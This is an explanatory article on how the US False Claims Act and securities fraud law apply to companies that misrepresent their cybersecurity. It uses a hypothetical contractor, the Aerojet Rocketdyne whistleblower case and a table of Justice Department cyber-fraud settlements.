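# False Claims Act and Securities Enforcement Against Misrepresented Cybersecurity

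## How US law punishes false statements about cybersecurity

US law can punish an organisation for lying about its cybersecurity even when nobody has broken into its systems. It does so mainly through the False Claims Act (FCA) and securities law. The FCA, a civil statute from the time of the Civil War, applies when the lie helps someone win or keep federal money. Securities law applies when the lie misleads people who buy or sell a company's shares. Congress wrote neither with computers in mind, and both rest on much older ideas about fraud.

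A hypothetical company, Tarn, shows which false statements each law covers. Tarn sells an online records system and claims to use multi-factor authentication everywhere, meaning that every login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. In fact, the engineers who run its servers log in with passwords alone, and its managers know this. Tarn makes the claim in the same words in a bid for a Pentagon contract, on a web page aimed at hospitals and banks, and in the slides it shows investors when it raises money.

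The bid becomes subject to the FCA once Tarn wins the contract and starts sending invoices. The web page is subject to contract law, ordinary fraud law and the consumer-protection laws that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce. The slides are subject to Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under it. These laws can overlap. Investors also read web pages, and the SEC built much of its case against the software company SolarWinds on one. The FCA may also cover Tarn's invoice to an ordinary customer, such as a hospital, if the customer pays it out of a federal grant.

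These laws punish false statements about security, not weak security itself. If Tarn had written in its bid that its engineers still used passwords alone, it might have lost the contract, but it would not have been liable under either law. A false statement can break these laws even if no break-in follows, while a company that described its defences honestly and then fell to a skilled attacker has defrauded nobody. Brenna Jenny, a senior official in the Justice Department's Civil Division, made a similar point at a conference of FCA lawyers in 2026. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, she said the department does not aim to punish the victims of data breaches, but pursues organisations whose assurances to the government do not match what they do.

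Defence contractors' assurances about cybersecurity usually start as contract terms. A standard Pentagon clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors whose systems hold certain sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal list of security requirements that includes multi-factor authentication. Contractors also score themselves against the list, starting from 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they don't meet. A contractor that fails to meet a requirement therefore breaks a contractual promise, and may commit fraud if it hides the failure.

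### The elements of a False Claims Act case

Congress passed the False Claims Act (FCA) in 1863, after hearings about contractors who had billed the Union for worthless or nonexistent goods. The Supreme Court's decision in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) recounts that history and shapes most modern FCA cases about broken contract terms. A plaintiff has to show that a claim for payment was false, that the defendant had scienter (the guilty state of mind required for fraud), and that the falsehood was material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay.

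The U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines a claim as a request or demand for federal money or property. The definition includes requests to a contractor or grantee who will spend federal money on the government's behalf or to advance a federal programme, which is how the hospital's grant could matter. Tarn's monthly invoices are requests for payment, though its bid is not, and a court counts each invoice separately when it adds up the penalties. The Act also covers anyone who causes another person to present a false claim, or who makes a false record or statement material to one. A subcontractor that gives a false assurance to the main contractor can therefore be liable even if it never billed the government itself.

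An invoice is factually false if it bills for software that the contractor never delivered. In most cybersecurity cases, the contractor delivers working software but breaks a condition that came with it. The case is still fairly simple if Tarn signs a form with each invoice stating that it meets every requirement of NIST SP 800-171, because the signed statement, which lawyers call an express certification, is either true or false.

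In an implied certification case, the contractor makes no expressly false statement. In Escobar, the Court assumed that the facts alleged in the complaint were true. Yarushka Rivera, who was on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, received counselling at a Massachusetts clinic. She reacted badly to a drug prescribed by a supposed doctor there, and later died of a seizure at 17. Her mother and stepfather then learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed, and that about 23 employees were counselling patients without a licence. The clinic's bills did not mention licences. They listed codes for services such as individual therapy, and identification numbers that corresponded to particular job titles.

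The Court held that such bills can be false because a half-truth can be a misrepresentation. Thomas used an old example from contract law, a land seller who mentions two planned roads near the property but not a third that might cut through it. Under Escobar, implied certification can support liability at least where the claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, and the defendant's failure to disclose that it broke a material requirement makes those representations misleading. The Court did not decide whether the clinic had committed fraud and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply the new test.

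If Tarn's invoice reads "secure hosting to Defense Department standard, March", it makes a specific representation, and failing to disclose the missing authentication arguably makes that representation a half-truth. An invoice that lists only a contract number and a sum is a harder case, because the Court declined in *Escobar* to decide whether every request for payment implies a legal right to the money. Lower courts have not settled such questions in the decade since, and Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro write in *Escobar at Ten* that the decision "continues to baffle litigants and courts alike".

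A plaintiff can challenge an invoice that contains no false statement if the contractor lied to get the contract. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), which Thomas cites in *Escobar*, contractors had colluded on their bids for federally funded work and claimed to have competed honestly. The Court held that they had violated the Act, because the government would not have put money into the fund that paid them if its officials had known of the collusion. On this theory, often called fraudulent inducement, Tarn's invoices are false even if every figure in them is accurate, because Tarn got the contract by lying in its bid.

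Liability for a false invoice under the False Claims Act also requires scienter. Congress defined "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and it did not require proof of a specific intent to defraud. For some years, defendants had a strong defense when a rule was ambiguous. They could argue that they had not "known" they were breaking it if a reasonable person could have read it their way. The Supreme Court largely rejected this defense in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023).

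The case concerned two groups of pharmacies, SuperValu and Safeway, that often had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices when they billed Medicare and Medicaid. The whistleblowers had evidence that Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales between 2008 and 2012, while it reported prices as high as $108. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the companies. It reasoned that the executives' actual beliefs were irrelevant because one could reasonably read "usual and customary" to mean the full retail price. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the defendant's beliefs when it submitted the claim are what matter. A company acts with deliberate ignorance if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and avoids checking. It acts recklessly if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk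 that the claim is false and submits it anyway. As in Escobar, the justices left it to the lower courts to decide whether these defendants had acted knowingly.

Under the old defence, Tarn's lawyers could have argued that "everywhere" meant every employee's office account and not the servers, and a reasonable reader might have agreed. That argument no longer helps if Tarn's managers themselves took the word to include the servers and knew that it was untrue. It does help a contractor that honestly misread the requirement. In practice, much depends on what people inside the company wrote to each other at the time, and an engineer's memo warning that the servers lack multi-factor authentication may be the most important document in the case.

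Materiality is probably where the defence has the most room. The Court called the standard "demanding" in Escobar, although the statute requires only that a falsehood have "a natural tendency to influence" payment. Minor or insubstantial breaches are not material. A requirement is also not material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment or has the option of refusing to pay. At oral argument, the government had accepted that a health contractor would violate the Act if it billed without disclosing that it used foreign staplers when a clause required American ones. The Court rejected that reading of the Act. But a requirement can be material without any label. If the government orders guns and forgets to specify that they must shoot, a seller who knows that it routinely cancels contracts for guns that do not shoot knows that the requirement is material.

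Multi-factor authentication falls between the gun and the stapler in importance, so courts look at how the government treats violations. If the government consistently refuses to pay when contractors break a requirement, and the defendant knows this, that is evidence that the requirement is material. If officials pay a claim in full despite actually knowing of the breach, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement is not material. Regularly paying similar claims in full with the same knowledge, and without signaling a change in position, is also strong evidence that it is not. Tarn's best argument would therefore be that the agency kept paying contractors after learning that many of them lacked multi-factor authentication. This makes it harder to use the law to raise security standards, because a requirement becomes harder to enforce as fraud when officials have long tolerated violations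 of it.

A defendant that loses pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. Congress set the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 and told agencies to adjust it for inflation. The Department of Justice's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025) raised the range to between $14,308 and $28,619. The White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because the inflation data for October 2025 was missing, according to PolicyRisk's *Railroad Board Freezes Penalties After Losing Inflation Data*.

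Suppose Tarn sent 24 monthly invoices, and a court finds that the service was worth $200,000 less without the authentication. The court would triple that to $600,000 and add penalties of between $343,392 and $686,856, for a total of roughly $943,000 to $1.29 million. The $200,000 is uncertain because the statute covers only damages that the government "sustains because of" the violation, and it is far from obvious what a missing login check is worth on a system that nobody has broken into.

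Penalties can matter as much as damages when a defendant loses in court. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a March 2026 judgment of about $31 million against a salesman in a pharmacy kickback case, of which $16.3 million was trebled damages and $14.7 million was penalties. The Justice Department has long refrained from seeking penalties in settlements, to encourage cooperation, so a settlement amount is a poor guide to what the defendant would have owed after losing in court. A court may also award double instead of triple damages if the violator gave officials everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation and cooperated fully, provided that no proceedings had begun and it did not know of any investigation.

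### How a whistleblower's suit runs

A contractor's engineers know how they log in, which the government can hardly see from the outside. The FCA gives them a reason to speak by letting a private person sue in the government's name for a share of any money the government recovers. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who files it is the relator.

If one of Tarn's engineers does so, the complaint goes to the court in secret, and the engineer must give the government a copy and a written account of substantially all the material evidence. Under the U.S. Code, the complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates, and Tarn receives no copy until the court orders it. The department can ask for more time if it shows good cause, and it usually does in complicated cases. In May 2026 it decided to speed up its review of suits about federally funded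 benefits that the states administer, setting a target of 60 days and an outer limit of 120. Lawyers at Gibson Dunn doubted that it could meet even the longer deadline.

The department then decides whether to intervene. If it does, it takes over the case. The engineer remains a party, but the government can settle over the engineer's objection if the court finds the terms fair, and it can drop the case after the engineer has had a chance for a hearing. If the department declines, the engineer may continue alone, but may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit fails and was clearly frivolous or vexatious. The department can still join later for good cause. A refusal to intervene is not a finding that the allegations are false. The government declined to take over the suit that Yarushka Rivera's mother and stepfather had filed, so they pursued it themselves and won in the appeals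 court. Universal Health Services, the company behind the clinic, then took the case to the Supreme Court.

The relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes the case, depending on how much the relator contributed, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. On a $4 million recovery, that is $600,000 to $1 million with the government and $1 million to $1.2 million without it. The defendant also pays the relator's reasonable legal fees. The court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and initiated the violation, and a relator who is criminally convicted for a role in it gets nothing. These limits could worry a head of security who wrote the false statement and later considers reporting it.

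Congress also required courts to dismiss a suit if its substance has already come out in the news media, a federal report or certain federal proceedings, unless the government objects. The rule exempts an "original source", such as someone who told the government before the news broke. Firms still search public spending data for signs of fraud, and by the Justice Department's count such firms have filed more than 45% of all qui tam suits since fiscal year 2024. They helped push the total from roughly 980 suits that year to nearly 1,300 the next. But spending data does not show login practices, so cybersecurity suits still seem to need an insider.

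If Tarn dismisses, demotes, threatens or harasses the engineer for bringing the suit, or for other lawful efforts to stop a violation, the engineer can sue within three years. The remedy is reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Contractors and agents have the same protection as employees. All of this assumes that qui tam suits remain lawful. Some defendants argue that the Constitution forbids them, and Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court.

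### Securities fraud

Tarn's slides raise the same question of honesty, but for a different audience. Rule 10b-5, reproduced in FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, forbids anyone to make an untrue statement of a material fact, or to omit a material fact needed to keep other statements from being misleading, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* explains that to win such a claim, the SEC must show a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter, and a connection to a securities transaction.

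Half-truths can violate this part of the rule, just as they can violate the FCA, and the Court noted in Escobar that it had used the idea in securities law as well. If Tarn's slides never mention how people log in, that silence does not break this part of the rule, even if investors would have wanted to know. Vague praise is usually safe too, because courts treat a line like "we take security seriously" as puffery, too general for anyone to rely on. A claim like "we use multi-factor authentication everywhere", by contrast, is specific enough for an auditor to check quickly.

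The FCA and securities law define materiality differently. Under the FCA, materiality depends on a false statement's effect on the payer, so courts consider how officials have actually behaved. Under securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. A defendant in a securities case therefore can't rely on officials' habit of paying anyway. But an investor is buying a whole company, and one missing control may look small next to its revenue. It looks larger if the company sells security, or if its biggest customer would leave on learning the truth.

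Scienter in securities law means an intent to deceive, though most courts also accept sufficiently serious recklessness. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC, like a private investor, must prove scienter under Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. It does not have to prove scienter under two parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the offer and sale of securities. Negligence is enough there. If Tarn's finance chief copied the sentence from the web page into the slides without asking anyone whether it was true, that could be enough to show negligence.

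Private investors who sue must prove that they bought or sold the shares, relied on the statement, and lost money because of it. Where shares trade on an efficient public market, courts generally presume reliance, on the theory that the price already reflects the company's public statements. The SEC does not have to prove any of these things. A federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Rana Research* (published by Justia) that the agency need not prove reliance when it seeks an injunction under the rule. Another appeals court explained that the government need not prove injury in an enforcement action, "because the purpose of such actions is deterrence, not compensation", as quoted in vLex's *String Of Recent Circuit Court Opinions Impact SEC Enforcement Program*. The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Sripetch v. SEC* in June 2026 that the SEC can take back a wrongdoer's profits without showing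 that investors lost money, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026).

A lie about authentication does not move the share price until a breach occurs or someone exposes the lie, so shareholders have no loss to sue over before then. Private suits therefore tend to follow a breach or an exposure that lowers the price. The SEC can act earlier if it learns of the lie.

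Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies as well as those listed on a stock exchange. It covers "any security", and using the mail or any means of interstate commerce, which in practice includes an email or a phone call, is enough to bring a sale within it. Even if Tarn is a start-up with a dozen shareholders, the rule covers its slides and what it tells buyers when its employees sell some of their own shares. Its investors would not have the presumption of reliance that comes with a public market, so each would have to show that the sentence about authentication played a part in the decision to buy. If Tarn later offers shares to the public, a stricter rule, Section 11 of the Securities Act, will apply to the registration statement it files.

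## Aerojet Rocketdyne: a security director sues his employer

Brian Markus was a senior cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne until September 2015. The next month he filed a qui tam suit accusing the company of misleading the government about its security to win contracts from the Pentagon and NASA. The case, *United States ex rel. Markus v. Aerojet Rocketdyne Holdings*, ran for more than six years. According to Baker McKenzie's *Aerojet settlement signals DOJ's sustained focus on combatting cyber fraud* (2022), it was the first FCA case about cybersecurity compliance to survive a motion to dismiss and a motion for summary judgment and reach trial. The two sides settled on the second day of trial, so no jury decided whether Aerojet had defrauded the government. The public record consists of Markus's allegations, Aerojet's answers, and the documents both sides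 submitted to the judge.

### From the breach to the lawsuit

Aerojet makes engines and power systems for missiles, launch vehicles and satellites. Aerojet General became Aerojet Rocketdyne when it merged with Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne, another engine maker. An outside firm described four incidents in which "huge quantities of data" had left the Rocketdyne network in a memo dated 4 September 2013. The firm gave details of repairs for only two incidents and warned that large quantities of data were still getting out. Aerojet later replied that the attack took place before the merger, when it did not control the critical systems, but acknowledged that the merged company then connected the networks.

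In November 2013 the Pentagon issued the first version of its security clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. It listed about 60 controls from an older and longer federal catalogue. A contractor that did not meet a control could explain why the control did not apply or what the contractor was doing instead. NIST SP 800-171 became part of the clause only later. NASA had its own clause, which did not allow alternatives.

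Aerojet hired Markus in June 2014. According to The Record's *Rocket maker agrees to pay $9 million to settle allegations*, Markus said the company promised him a budget of $10 million to $15 million, five to ten employees and up to 25 contractors, but that he got $3.8 million, two employees and seven contractors. He also alleged that Aerojet would tell the government it had certain security equipment when the equipment was still in a box and not connected to anything.

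That year Aerojet paid a consulting firm, Emagined Security, to check its systems against the Pentagon's clause. The auditors found that the company fully met 5 of 59 required controls, partly met 35 and did not meet 19. Aerojet did not dispute the figure of five. According to Vumetric's *Defense contractor pays $9m to settle whistleblower's cybersecurity allegations* (2022), Markus alleged that the consultants estimated that full compliance would cost more than $34.5 million over five years. He also alleged that a team from the accounting firm EY, while testing the network, accessed rocket design blueprints and took over the company's security cameras, which let them watch and listen.

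Aerojet described its compliance more favorably to its customers. In September 2014 it sent the Army a table that listed ten controls as "in place and compliant", and it sent the same table to several other agencies. In a letter to the Air Force that year, it wrote that it complied with the majority of the clause's requirements. Markus also alleged that Aerojet reported state-sponsored hacking attempts but left out that the targeted systems fell short of the minimum requirements, according to FCW's *Federal contractor to pay $9M to resolve cyber-related false claims case* (2022).

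Markus says that in July 2015 he refused to sign documents stating that the company now complied. He called its ethics hotline and filed an internal report. Aerojet dismissed him on 14 September, and he sued on 29 October. His complaint stayed under seal while the Justice Department decided whether to intervene. The statute initially allows 60 days for this decision, but the department took more than two and a half years. On 5 June 2018 it declined, and Markus continued the case without it.

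### Why partial disclosure did not end the case

Aerojet asked the court to dismiss the suit. On such a motion, a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Judge William Shubb of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the motion in May 2019 in a *Memorandum & Order* (2019). On the fraud claims, the parties disputed only materiality.

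Aerojet's main argument was that it had told its customers it did not comply. This was a serious defence because, under *Escobar*, it matters a great deal what officials knew when they paid. If Aerojet had disclosed its noncompliance and the Pentagon had bought the engines anyway, it is hard to see how Aerojet deceived anyone.

Shubb accepted that Aerojet might have disclosed some of its non-compliance, but Markus alleged that it had not disclosed the full extent. He said a letter of 18 September 2014 misstated which equipment, firewalls and controls the company had, did not report on every required control, and presented only selected data. If so, the officials who read it knew of only part of the problem, and their decision to go ahead is evidence only about that part. The letter could also be a misleading half-truth.

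One of Aerojet's own exhibits helped Markus. In it, a Defense Department representative advised the official handling a contract that the department could not waive the security rules, even for urgent work. The official could still award the contract, but Aerojet could not store or process controlled technical information until it complied fully. After reading Aerojet's letter, the representative thought that compliance would be "a relatively simple matter". Someone who had seen an audit with 19 unmet controls might well have thought otherwise. The extent of Aerojet's noncompliance could therefore affect the award, even though everyone involved knew that the company did not yet comply fully.

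Aerojet also pointed out that the Pentagon and NASA had kept signing contracts with it after the government investigated Markus's claims. Shubb answered that materiality depends on what mattered to officials when they signed or paid on the contracts in the suit, and that later contracts might rest on different facts. He gave no weight to the Justice Department's decision not to intervene, since the government had not intervened in *Escobar* either and may have many reasons for leaving a case to a relator.

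Aerojet also argued that the agencies were buying missile defence and rocket engines, not cybersecurity. Shubb thought the two were hard to separate, because a contractor not allowed to handle the technical data might be unable to do all of the engine work. Finally, Aerojet argued that the whole defence industry was behind on compliance and that the Pentagon had repeatedly eased its rules in response. Shubb wrote that even if officials never expected perfection, the degree of compliance could still influence them, and that Aerojet had not shown that the government knowingly paid any company as far behind as Aerojet was.

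The fraud claims therefore went ahead. Shubb dismissed a conspiracy claim because, under the law, a company cannot conspire with its own subsidiary or officers. He sent Markus's employment claims, including an FCA claim that Aerojet had fired him in retaliation for objecting, to private arbitration under an agreement Markus had with the company. The public case then concerned only what Aerojet had told the government.

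### The Justice Department returns

Both sides later asked for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the important facts. On 20 October 2021, two weeks after announcing its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, an enforcement programme for cases of this kind, the department filed a brief on the legal issues. It had declined to take over the case, but any damages would still be the government's.

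The US Department of Justice's *United States' Statement of Interest in Connection with Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2021) disputes the idea that the government knew the truth and paid anyway. It compares the Emagined audit with Aerojet's letter to the Air Force, in which the company claimed to meet a majority of the requirements and indicated that it met all of them at least in part. It also argues that Markus's lawsuit did not by itself give officials knowledge of a breach, because hundreds of relators accuse contractors every year and an agency cannot cancel a contract each time over an unproven complaint.

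The department went further and argued that even payment with full knowledge does not necessarily show that a requirement is immaterial, because the government sometimes cannot do without the goods. It cited a case about supplies for American troops in a war zone. This is a reasonable point, but it would considerably weaken the *Escobar* test in defence contracting, where the government often has few other suppliers. Caleb Hayes-Deats, a lawyer who handles FCA cases, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial Could Be DOJ Bellweather*. He suggested that materiality may be harder to prove when an agency is buying something specialised that it cannot easily get elsewhere, since a security lapse is then less likely to change its decision to pay.

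### The 2022 ruling, claim by claim

Shubb decided the motions on 1 February 2022, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order* (2022). He first narrowed the 18 contracts Markus had named to seven. He excluded six that dated from after Markus filed suit, as he had in 2019. Of the other 12, six contained one of the security clauses and a seventh incorporated the Pentagon's clause through an attached form. Markus argued that the remaining five incorporated the requirements through other documents, but he did not produce those documents.

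Two theories of fraud remained. The first, false certification, required Markus to show an invoice in which Aerojet had expressly or implicitly misrepresented its compliance. His only example came from a NASA contract awarded in April 2016, six months after he sued. Shubb had excluded the later contracts, so Markus had no invoice to support the claim, and Aerojet won on it. Shubb did not decide whether a contractor that bills for rocket engines implies anything about the network where it keeps the designs.

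The second theory was promissory fraud, also called fraudulent inducement, which did not require Markus to show a false statement on any invoice. Both sides sought summary judgment on this claim, and Shubb denied both requests.

Aerojet had evidence that it had disclosed its noncompliance. One witness testified that she understood from Aerojet's letter that the company was not in compliance. Other records showed that officials acknowledged the shortfall and worked with Aerojet towards a waiver. The company had also raised the subject in meetings and calls, although nobody recorded what it said.

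Aerojet, however, offered no explanation for listing ten compliant controls when its auditors had found five. The employees preparing the table had acknowledged in emails that the number was five. The court had no evidence that Aerojet had told the agencies about the 2013 breaches or acted on the outside firm's recommendations, or that the agencies knew one auditing firm had broken into the network within four hours. Shubb concluded that a jury could find that the agencies would not have regarded Aerojet's security as adequate if they had known.

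The gap between five controls and ten is small when the contract requires 59. An official who accepted a contractor with ten might have accepted one with five. The 19 controls that Aerojet did not meet at all, and the possibility that data was still leaking, seem more likely to have changed an official's mind.

Shubb also found a genuine dispute on each of the other elements. On scienter, Markus had evidence that Aerojet knew what the clauses required, knew the audit results, and gave the agencies different information. On materiality, the clauses were express terms of the contracts, though under *Escobar* that alone would not be enough. Aerojet had evidence that the government bought from other contractors it knew were non-compliant, but Shubb could not treat their cases as comparable without knowing how far behind those companies were. To prove causation, Markus had to show that the government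 would not have made the same deal without the deception. Shubb thought a jury could find that fully informed agencies might have refused to sign or paid a different price.

### What a working engine is worth

The possibility of a different price raises the hardest question in the case, which is how much the government lost, if anything. Nobody claimed that the engines failed, but Markus asked Shubb to award $19,044,039,117, three times the total of all invoices paid under the contracts he said Aerojet had obtained by fraud. Aerojet answered that the government had received the goods it ordered and had lost nothing.

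Suppose the Army pays $100 million for engines that work perfectly, from a contractor that hid the state of its network. On Markus's measure, the loss is the whole $100 million, because the Army would not have signed if it had known, and trebling makes the award $300 million. The rival measure subtracts the value of what the Army received. If an informed buyer would have paid that contractor $95 million for the same engines, the loss is $5 million and the award is $15 million. Aerojet's position is, in effect, that the engines were worth the full $100 million, which would make both the loss and the trebled award zero. The contractor would still owe a penalty for each false claim. Hinckley Allen's *The Future of DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative After Aerojet* gives the penalty at the time as $12,537 to $25,076 per claim, so 40 invoices would cost the contractor between about $500,000 and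 $1 million.

The obvious weakness of the full-price measure is that the Army keeps the engines. The sponsorship case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong raised the same problem. The US Postal Service had paid $32 million to sponsor his team, whose contract forbade doping. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected the full-price measure and held that damages would be the $32 million minus the sponsorship's actual value to the Postal Service, if any.

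Aerojet's figure of zero has a weakness too. The Justice Department argued that the government had paid for both the engines and the safe storage of its technical data, and had received only the engines. It cited an earlier case in which a supplier of brake shoes for Army vehicles had skipped the periodic testing its contract required. An appeals court upheld an award of damages because the Army had paid for tested brake shoes but had not received them. On this view, the government loses money when it pays for security and doesn't get it, whether or not anyone breaks in. If someone does, the loss may be much greater. An adversary with the designs might learn to defeat the missile, and the department's lawyers thought a breach could conceivably wipe out the engines' value. In the example, if stolen designs reduce the engines' value to $60 million, the loss is $40 million and the award is $120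 million.

None of this shows how a jury could have arrived at the $95 million. Hayes-Deats observed that a security violation exposes the buyer to an unwanted risk without necessarily making the goods worse, and that the cost of such a risk is hard to estimate. A jury might have started with what proper security would have cost. Trebling the $34.5 million that Markus attributed to the consultants gives $103.5 million, though the consultants' estimate covered five years and the company's systems in general, not seven contracts. A jury might also have found a breach of the rules but no provable loss. In a plastic pipe case that the department discussed in its own brief, jurors found that the pipe fell short of industry standards, but the plaintiffs failed to prove damages.

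Shubb wrote that Markus was in effect asking him to find that the engines had no economic value, while Aerojet was asking him to find that they had their full value. He found that the record supported neither claim and left the amount of damages, if any, to the jury. Some lawyers have read more into the ruling. Hinckley Allen writes that the court rejected the working-engines argument, and the National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement* says Markus persuaded the court that the government was also buying secure storage. But the Justice Department made the storage argument, and Shubb did not adopt it, ruling only that Aerojet had not shown the loss to be zero.

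### The second day of trial

The trial opened on 26 April 2022 and was due to last about 15 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Fraud Trial to Begin in April* (2022). The parties chose a jury and made their opening statements, in which Markus's lawyers contrasted Aerojet's work on missile defence with the state of its network. They settled the next day, before any witness had testified. *Aerojet Settles False Claims Act Case*, by Ward, Reynolds and Angle, notes that the Justice Department had to consent to the deal. By consenting, the department also gave up the chance of a verdict.

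Aerojet agreed to pay $9 million. Markus received $2.61 million of it, or 29 percent, near the top of the 25 to 30 percent range for a relator who proceeds without the government. The company also paid confidential amounts for legal fees and to end its separate dispute with Markus, his lawyer said in Bloomberg Law's *Aerojet Rocketdyne, Whistleblower Settle Cybersecurity Suit* (2022). Aerojet admitted no wrongdoing. The US Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million to Resolve False Claims Act*, published that July, describes the claims as allegations only, with no determination of liability.

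The payment was small compared with the value of the contracts. Dividing Markus's $19 billion by three gives invoices of about $6.35 billion, and $9 million is 0.14 percent of that. But he gave that figure before Shubb reduced the 18 contracts to seven, and Shubb never said what the seven were worth, so the settlement's share of the contracts that went to trial is uncertain. Shepardson and Singh's *Aerojet Rocketdyne to pay $9 mln to resolve U.S. cybersecurity allegations* cites another court filing, in which Markus put the federal money that Aerojet received through fraud between July 2013 and September 2015 at more than $2.6 billion. The settlement is about 0.35 percent of that sum. Lawyers disagree on how much he was seeking at trial. Baker McKenzie gives $19 billion, while the National Law Review gives a minimum of $2.6 billion before trebling.

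Because damages are trebled, a jury would have had to find a loss of only $3 million to match the $9 million settlement. If the contracts were worth $2.6 billion, that loss is a little over 0.1 percent of the price. Aerojet would therefore have owed more than it paid if jurors had found fraud and thought that the missing security reduced the contracts' value even slightly. It also faced penalties and possible suspension or debarment, which would have shut it out of new federal contracts. Markus could have lost on materiality or causation and received nothing from the fraud claim. The small settlement is consistent with either a weak case or a strong one with unpredictable damages.

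For a company deciding whether to be honest about its security, it may be more useful to compare the $9 million settlement with the cost of fixing the problems. If the consultants' estimate was as Markus alleged, the settlement was about a quarter of what full compliance would have cost. Aerojet's total cost was higher, since it had also paid its own lawyers for years and undisclosed sums to Markus's side. Even so, it is not clear that the deception he alleged would have been a bad bargain financially.

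The case settled before a jury decided whether Aerojet had disclosed enough about its security. Jurors would also have decided whether the agencies cared about the difference between the security Aerojet described and the security it had, given that, by Aerojet's account, the Pentagon had never cancelled a contract or withheld a payment over cybersecurity. If they found fraud, they would have had to put a dollar value on the missing protection, and an appeals court might then have reviewed how they did it. Shubb's two rulings remain. Under them, a relator can get a case like this to a jury despite partial disclosure and continued payment, though other judges may find the rulings persuasive but need not follow them.

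## The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative and its settlements, 2021 to 2026

The Justice Department announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on 6 October 2021, two weeks before it filed its brief in the Aerojet case. The department gave the Civil Division's fraud section the job of using the FCA against contractors and grant recipients whose security fell short of what they had promised, and invited tips from the public. The Initiative created no new offence or penalty. Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the department would "extract very hefty fines", according to Arnold & Porter's *Justice Department Takes the FCA Online* (2021).

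The Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Announces New Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative* lists three kinds of conduct the department would pursue: knowingly selling deficient cybersecurity products or services, knowingly misrepresenting security practices, and knowingly breaking a duty to monitor and report breaches. Monaco spoke mostly about hidden breaches, saying that too many companies believed hiding a breach was less risky than reporting it. The department also wanted to protect honest bidders, since a company that pays for the required security has higher costs than a rival that only claims to have it.

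Most of the cases have been about misrepresentation, as Brenna Jenny's remarks to FCA lawyers suggest, and no settlement so far seems to rest mainly on a concealed breach. The Justice Department has stopped using the Initiative's name, which dated from the Biden administration, but it has brought more cases than before. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) counts fifteen settlements since the launch, nine of them in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. Those nine brought in over $52 million, less than 1 percent of the more than $6.8 billion recovered under the FCA that year.

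Before the Initiative, the only public FCA cases about cybersecurity were against Aerojet and the network equipment maker Cisco. James Glenn had warned of flaws in Cisco's video surveillance software, and according to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*, he was first ignored and then fired. The suit against Cisco began in 2011, and the company settled it in 2019 for $8.6 million.

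### The settlements to date

Most of the figures below come from Justice Department announcements. The department no longer groups these cases under one name, so a small settlement from 2026 could be missing. The third column lists allegations, not findings.

| Company and date | Amount | What the company allegedly misrepresented or failed to do | Whistleblower's share | Breach or exposure of data |
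|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, July 2019 | $8.6M | Sold surveillance software with known flaws | Over $1M | None reported |
| Comprehensive Health Services, Mar 2022 | $930,000 | Secure storage of medical records at overseas clinics | Not announced | Records open to other staff |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, Apr 2022 | $9M | Extent of compliance with Pentagon and NASA clauses | $2.61M | Data thefts in 2013 |
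| Jelly Bean Communications, Mar 2023 | $293,771 | Secure hosting of a children's health insurance site | No whistleblower | Hackers reached over 500,000 applications |
| Verizon Business, Sept 2023 | $4.1M | Required controls on agencies' internet service | None; company disclosed it | None reported |
| Insight Global, May 2024 | $2.7M | Protection of Covid contact-tracing data | $499,500 | Health data left accessible |
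| Guidehouse and Nan McKay, June 2024 | $11.3M | Security testing of a rent-assistance site | $1.95M | Applicants' data exposed online |
| ASRC Federal Data Solutions, Oct 2024 | $306,722 | Safe storage of Medicare patients' data | No whistleblower | Hackers breached a subcontractor's server |
| Pennsylvania State University, Oct 2024 | $1.25M | NIST SP 800-171 controls on 15 contracts and subcontracts | $250,000 | None alleged |
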